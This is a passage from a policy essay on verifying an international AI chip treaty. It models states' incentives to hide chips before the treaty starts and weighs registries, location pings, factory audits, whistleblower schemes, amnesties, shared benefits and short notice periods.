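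Destroying the declared chips would also make hidden ones much more valuable, as would a stricter treaty. If each country had a reserve of 1 million H100-equivalents, one that had hidden another 500,000 would have a 50 per cent advantage after a breakdown. Smaller reserves would leave less computing power to use if the deal collapsed, but they would give each side more reason to hide chips before the deal as insurance. "Plan A" estimates that a collapse within ten years is as likely as not.

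## Measures that make hiding before entry less worthwhile

Both AI proposals leave governments with reasons to hide chips before the entry date. A treaty's designers could use the two-state model to look for ways to weaken those reasons. In the model's first example, inspectors had a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden stock, and hiding was worthwhile. Each row of the table changes only one quantity.

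| Quantity | In the example | Hiding stops paying at | Measures that might move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 20% | 27% | Registries, location checks, factory audits, whistleblowers |
| Penalty if caught | 20 | 30 | Sanctions, loss of shared benefits |
| Gain from an undetected stock | 10 | 7.5 | Shared access to AI, looser limits |
| Cost of hiding | 1 | 2 | Short notice, which forces a state to rush |

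### Registries and sales records

Most published proposals concern detection, and the simplest is to start counting early. A registry would list each AI chip's type, serial number, owner and location from the day of sale. Suppose a registry begins when a country has about 100,000 chips, counts those to within 10 per cent, and counts later additions to within 1 per cent. By the time the country has a million chips, the registry could be wrong by 19,000. If inspectors only started counting then, also to within 10 per cent, they could be wrong by 100,000. At the growth rate in *AI 2040*, this tenfold increase would take just over two and a half years.

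Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list tracking existing chips and their supply chain among the measures that must start early. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. South Africa's enrichment records, which the plant's operators kept for their own use years before any inspector was due, are an encouraging precedent.

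But a registry can also lead states to expect seizure. In the first example, if news of a registry raised the probability of the regime from 10 to 40 per cent, hiding would go from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 0.6, and the registry would have to raise the chance of detection from 20 to 30 per cent to cancel that change. Governments could reduce this problem by setting up registries for everyday purposes, such as enforcing export controls, before any treaty is in prospect.

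### Location checks, and who runs them

A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. In the ping-based version, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated such a method on Nvidia H100s and argues for making these checks standard. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

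The US Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026), and lawmakers then negotiated over adding it to the annual defence bill. The text of that bill, released on 8 December, would require businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Nvidia has already said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

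The Chip Security Act as drafted would accept facility inspections, company attestations or pings. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track the chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the checks could make the chips easier to hack.

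The most careful assessment of chip tracking is probably CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by researchers at Georgetown University. They favour pings run by a trusted third party, physical inspections to follow up leads, and a single body that knows where every chip should be, even after several resales. They think this would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial" price. They also think the approach's shortcomings have received too little attention.

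Location checks would help a treaty less than they help export controls. A check accurate to 1,000 kilometres might show that a chip had left Singapore for Beijing, but not that it had moved from a declared data centre to a hidden building in the next town. A disconnected chip cannot respond to a check, and its owner can say that it broke. If 5 per cent of a country's 100,000 chips fail each year, 5,000 unresponsive chips will look normal unless inspectors insist on seeing the broken chips.

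The American legislation has further gaps. It covers chips that go abroad, so it would reveal nothing about the stock inside the United States, and China's own chips would not carry the mechanism. The March version also gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, which would give buyers notice and time to stock up on chips without tracking. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also notes that the text calls for "periodic" audits. Unless the visits are random or at very short notice, an owner can move chips before the auditors arrive.

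China's government has denounced the act and two related chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that American safety terms have doubled as tools of industrial policy and given export controls "a respectable name". But Dong supports verification and argues, contrary to the usual advice, that cooperation should come before trust, as it did in Cold War arms control. Dong wants checks that are continuous, independent and jointly designed, with cryptographic records that prove what a developer did without exposing its model.

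In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), Chinese and Western researchers also stress research on verification that both countries can trust. They divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and say that some are much more mature than others. If they and Dong are right, China is unlikely to accept a registry that only American officials can read. A jointly designed registry would be more acceptable, but negotiating it would warn both governments earlier that limits might follow.

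### Audits of chip factories

Auditors at a factory can count chips before anyone can divert them. They compare the silicon that goes in with the working chips and rejects that come out. Suppose a factory makes a million processors a year and reports that 40 per cent are faulty. If only 38 per cent are, 20,000 working chips are missing from the accounts. Auditors would therefore have to test the rejects or watch staff destroy them. They could also compare the output with deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, which every one of these processors needs.

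Factory audits matter more if hidden sites can be small. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. Chip factories are few and large either way. Their owners would dislike the audits, which would expose failure rates that are valuable commercial secrets. The audits would also miss every chip that left the factory before they began.

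### Whistleblowers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checks on declared computing from the search for undeclared computing. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A sensor can't measure a chip it isn't attached to, so people are especially important for finding hidden chips.

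Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Small changes in loyalty could matter. In the earlier example of a 20-person project, raising each person's chance of reporting it from 1 to 1.6 per cent would raise the chance that at least one person does from 18 to 28 per cent. That would be just enough to deter hiding in the two-state model's first example.

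In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports and protect them from retaliation (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026)). The bill then went to the House. An American law can do little for a technician inside a secret Chinese laboratory, or for an American who would be exposing the government's own classified project. A treaty could require both countries to protect such people, but a government with a secret project would still decide whether to honour that requirement.

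Rewards also invite false reports, and a rival could plant one to get inspectors into a sensitive building. Baker and colleagues want reports to be confidential and narrow in scope. They warn more generally that verification without such limits could leak secrets and concentrate power.

### How much detection is enough?

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this question when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, so inspectors would have had to visit some suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The two governments also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

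Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. Each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The number of inspections may have mattered less than how well instruments could narrow down where to inspect. If instruments detected 100 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test, seven random inspections would have a 7 per cent chance of finding it. If better instruments left only ten suspicious tremors, including the test, three inspections would have a 30 per cent chance. A good chip registry could similarly reduce the number of buildings that inspectors need to enter, which would make a small quota easier to accept.

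Daley's main claim, however, is that progress on one problem in AI verification can worsen another. Software that is better at spotting a violation in a data centre's records is also better at working out the owner's secret methods from them. The owner may then insist on handing over less, which leaves more doubt and gives domestic opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more inspections.

### Amnesty for corrected declarations

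An amnesty would let a state correct its declaration for a limited time without punishment. The best argument for one is the cheater's dilemma Iraq faced, in which its admissions brought more suspicion and no relief from sanctions. An amnesty would also help a government that discovers after entry that its army or companies had hidden something.

But an amnesty lowers the expected penalty for hiding. Suppose the states in the first example don't yet know how good the inspectors will be. The inspectors are equally likely to be weak, finding a hidden stock 10 per cent of the time, or strong, finding it 50 per cent of the time. Once the regime has begun, keeping the stock secret is worth 7 against weak inspectors and −5 against strong ones.

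| Penalty for owning up | What a hider does if inspectors are strong | Net gain from hiding at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (no amnesty) | Stays silent | −0.5 |
| 4 (partial amnesty) | Owns up | −0.25 |
| 0 (full amnesty) | Owns up | +0.75 |

With a full amnesty, the state can hide its chips, see how good the inspectors are, and admit to having hidden the chips only if the inspectors are strong. In the example, a partial amnesty prevents this as long as the penalty for admitting it is between 3 and 5. One such penalty would be to make the state give up the chips it hid. No negotiator could set the penalty so precisely in practice, but a small penalty for a late admission seems better than none or the full amount.

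An amnesty would also conflict with two of the measures for detecting hidden chips. The serial numbers of smuggled chips could lead prosecutors to the people who supplied them, so a state that wanted to protect its suppliers would leave those chips off the list unless the amnesty covered the suppliers too. Covering them would mean forgiving the smuggling that export controls are supposed to punish. And a whistleblower scheme that pays informants a share of the penalties, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's does, would have nothing to pay them if the state declared its hidden chips first and avoided the penalties.

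### Benefits that a cheat would lose

A treaty can also give members benefits that they would lose if inspectors caught them cheating. In the first example, with a 20 per cent chance of detection, benefits worth 10 would be enough to make hiding unattractive. If the chance were only 5 per cent, they would have to be worth 130. Such benefits therefore increase the effect of good inspection but can't replace it.

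Benefits that reduce the gain from hiding depend less on inspectors. If every member could use the most capable AI, a secret project would offer less of an advantage. In the example, even with a 5 per cent chance of detection, hiding would stop being worthwhile if the gain to the hider and the loss to its rival both fell from 10 to about 3.

Harack and colleagues consider several ways for states to share the benefits of AI. States could pool chips and staff in a joint project, which the researchers think other members could verify today. They cite as a precedent the European Coal and Steel Community, which put industries central to its members' security under common rules. States could also give each other chips or knowledge, but only if the giver could tolerate the risk of misuse. A state could use what it learned from a joint project on hidden chips, so sharing access to finished AI services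 is safer than sharing training methods or model weights. The benefits should also arrive gradually, because a state that already has them has little left to lose by cheating. Syria was in that position once it had avoided the air strikes.

A less ambitious treaty would also reduce the gain from hiding chips. Daley examines an agreement under which the United States and China could continue to develop AI but would have to declare their largest training runs and allow monitoring of them. Because both countries would still be developing AI, a hidden stock of chips would let one surprise the other but would not give it a monopoly. Daley concedes that a country confident of turning its lead into lasting dominance would have no reason to join.

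### Short notice

A short interval between announcement and entry gives states less time to divert chips. In the earlier calculation, cutting the notice period from 20 months to three would reduce the expected hidden stock from about 3,600 chips to about 1,300. Rushing would probably also make diversion more expensive and mistakes more likely, and a state could not build a data centre for the chips in three months.

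The inspectors would have to be ready just as quickly, and they are not ready now. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on the computing done inside data centres, but that five years of serious effort would make this possible. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round checks built into or attached to chips until researchers make substantial progress. A treaty that took effect next month would therefore give states little time to hide chips but would rely on weak inspection.

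One measure is to do the technical work on verification before there is an agreement. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues from nuclear experience that the main obstacles to verification have been political, and that experts should prepare even when an agreement looks unlikely. In 1988, for example, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, two years before a treaty limiting the size of such tests took effect. IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

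Five years of visible preparation would give states a long but vague warning. Governments could reduce the hiding this allows by counting chips well before they restrict them. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, without any new technology. A treaty could also ask each state to declare what it owned on a date before the announcement and to account for every change since then. This would leave a gap in the records for chips diverted after that date, but not for chips hidden earlier.

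Haste also causes honest mistakes. A country whose chips belong to thousands of companies could not list them all correctly in a few weeks, and inspectors might think the omissions were deliberate. States would need time after entry to correct their lists without penalty. But a state that had hidden chips on purpose could use that time to see how good the inspectors were before deciding whether to admit it.
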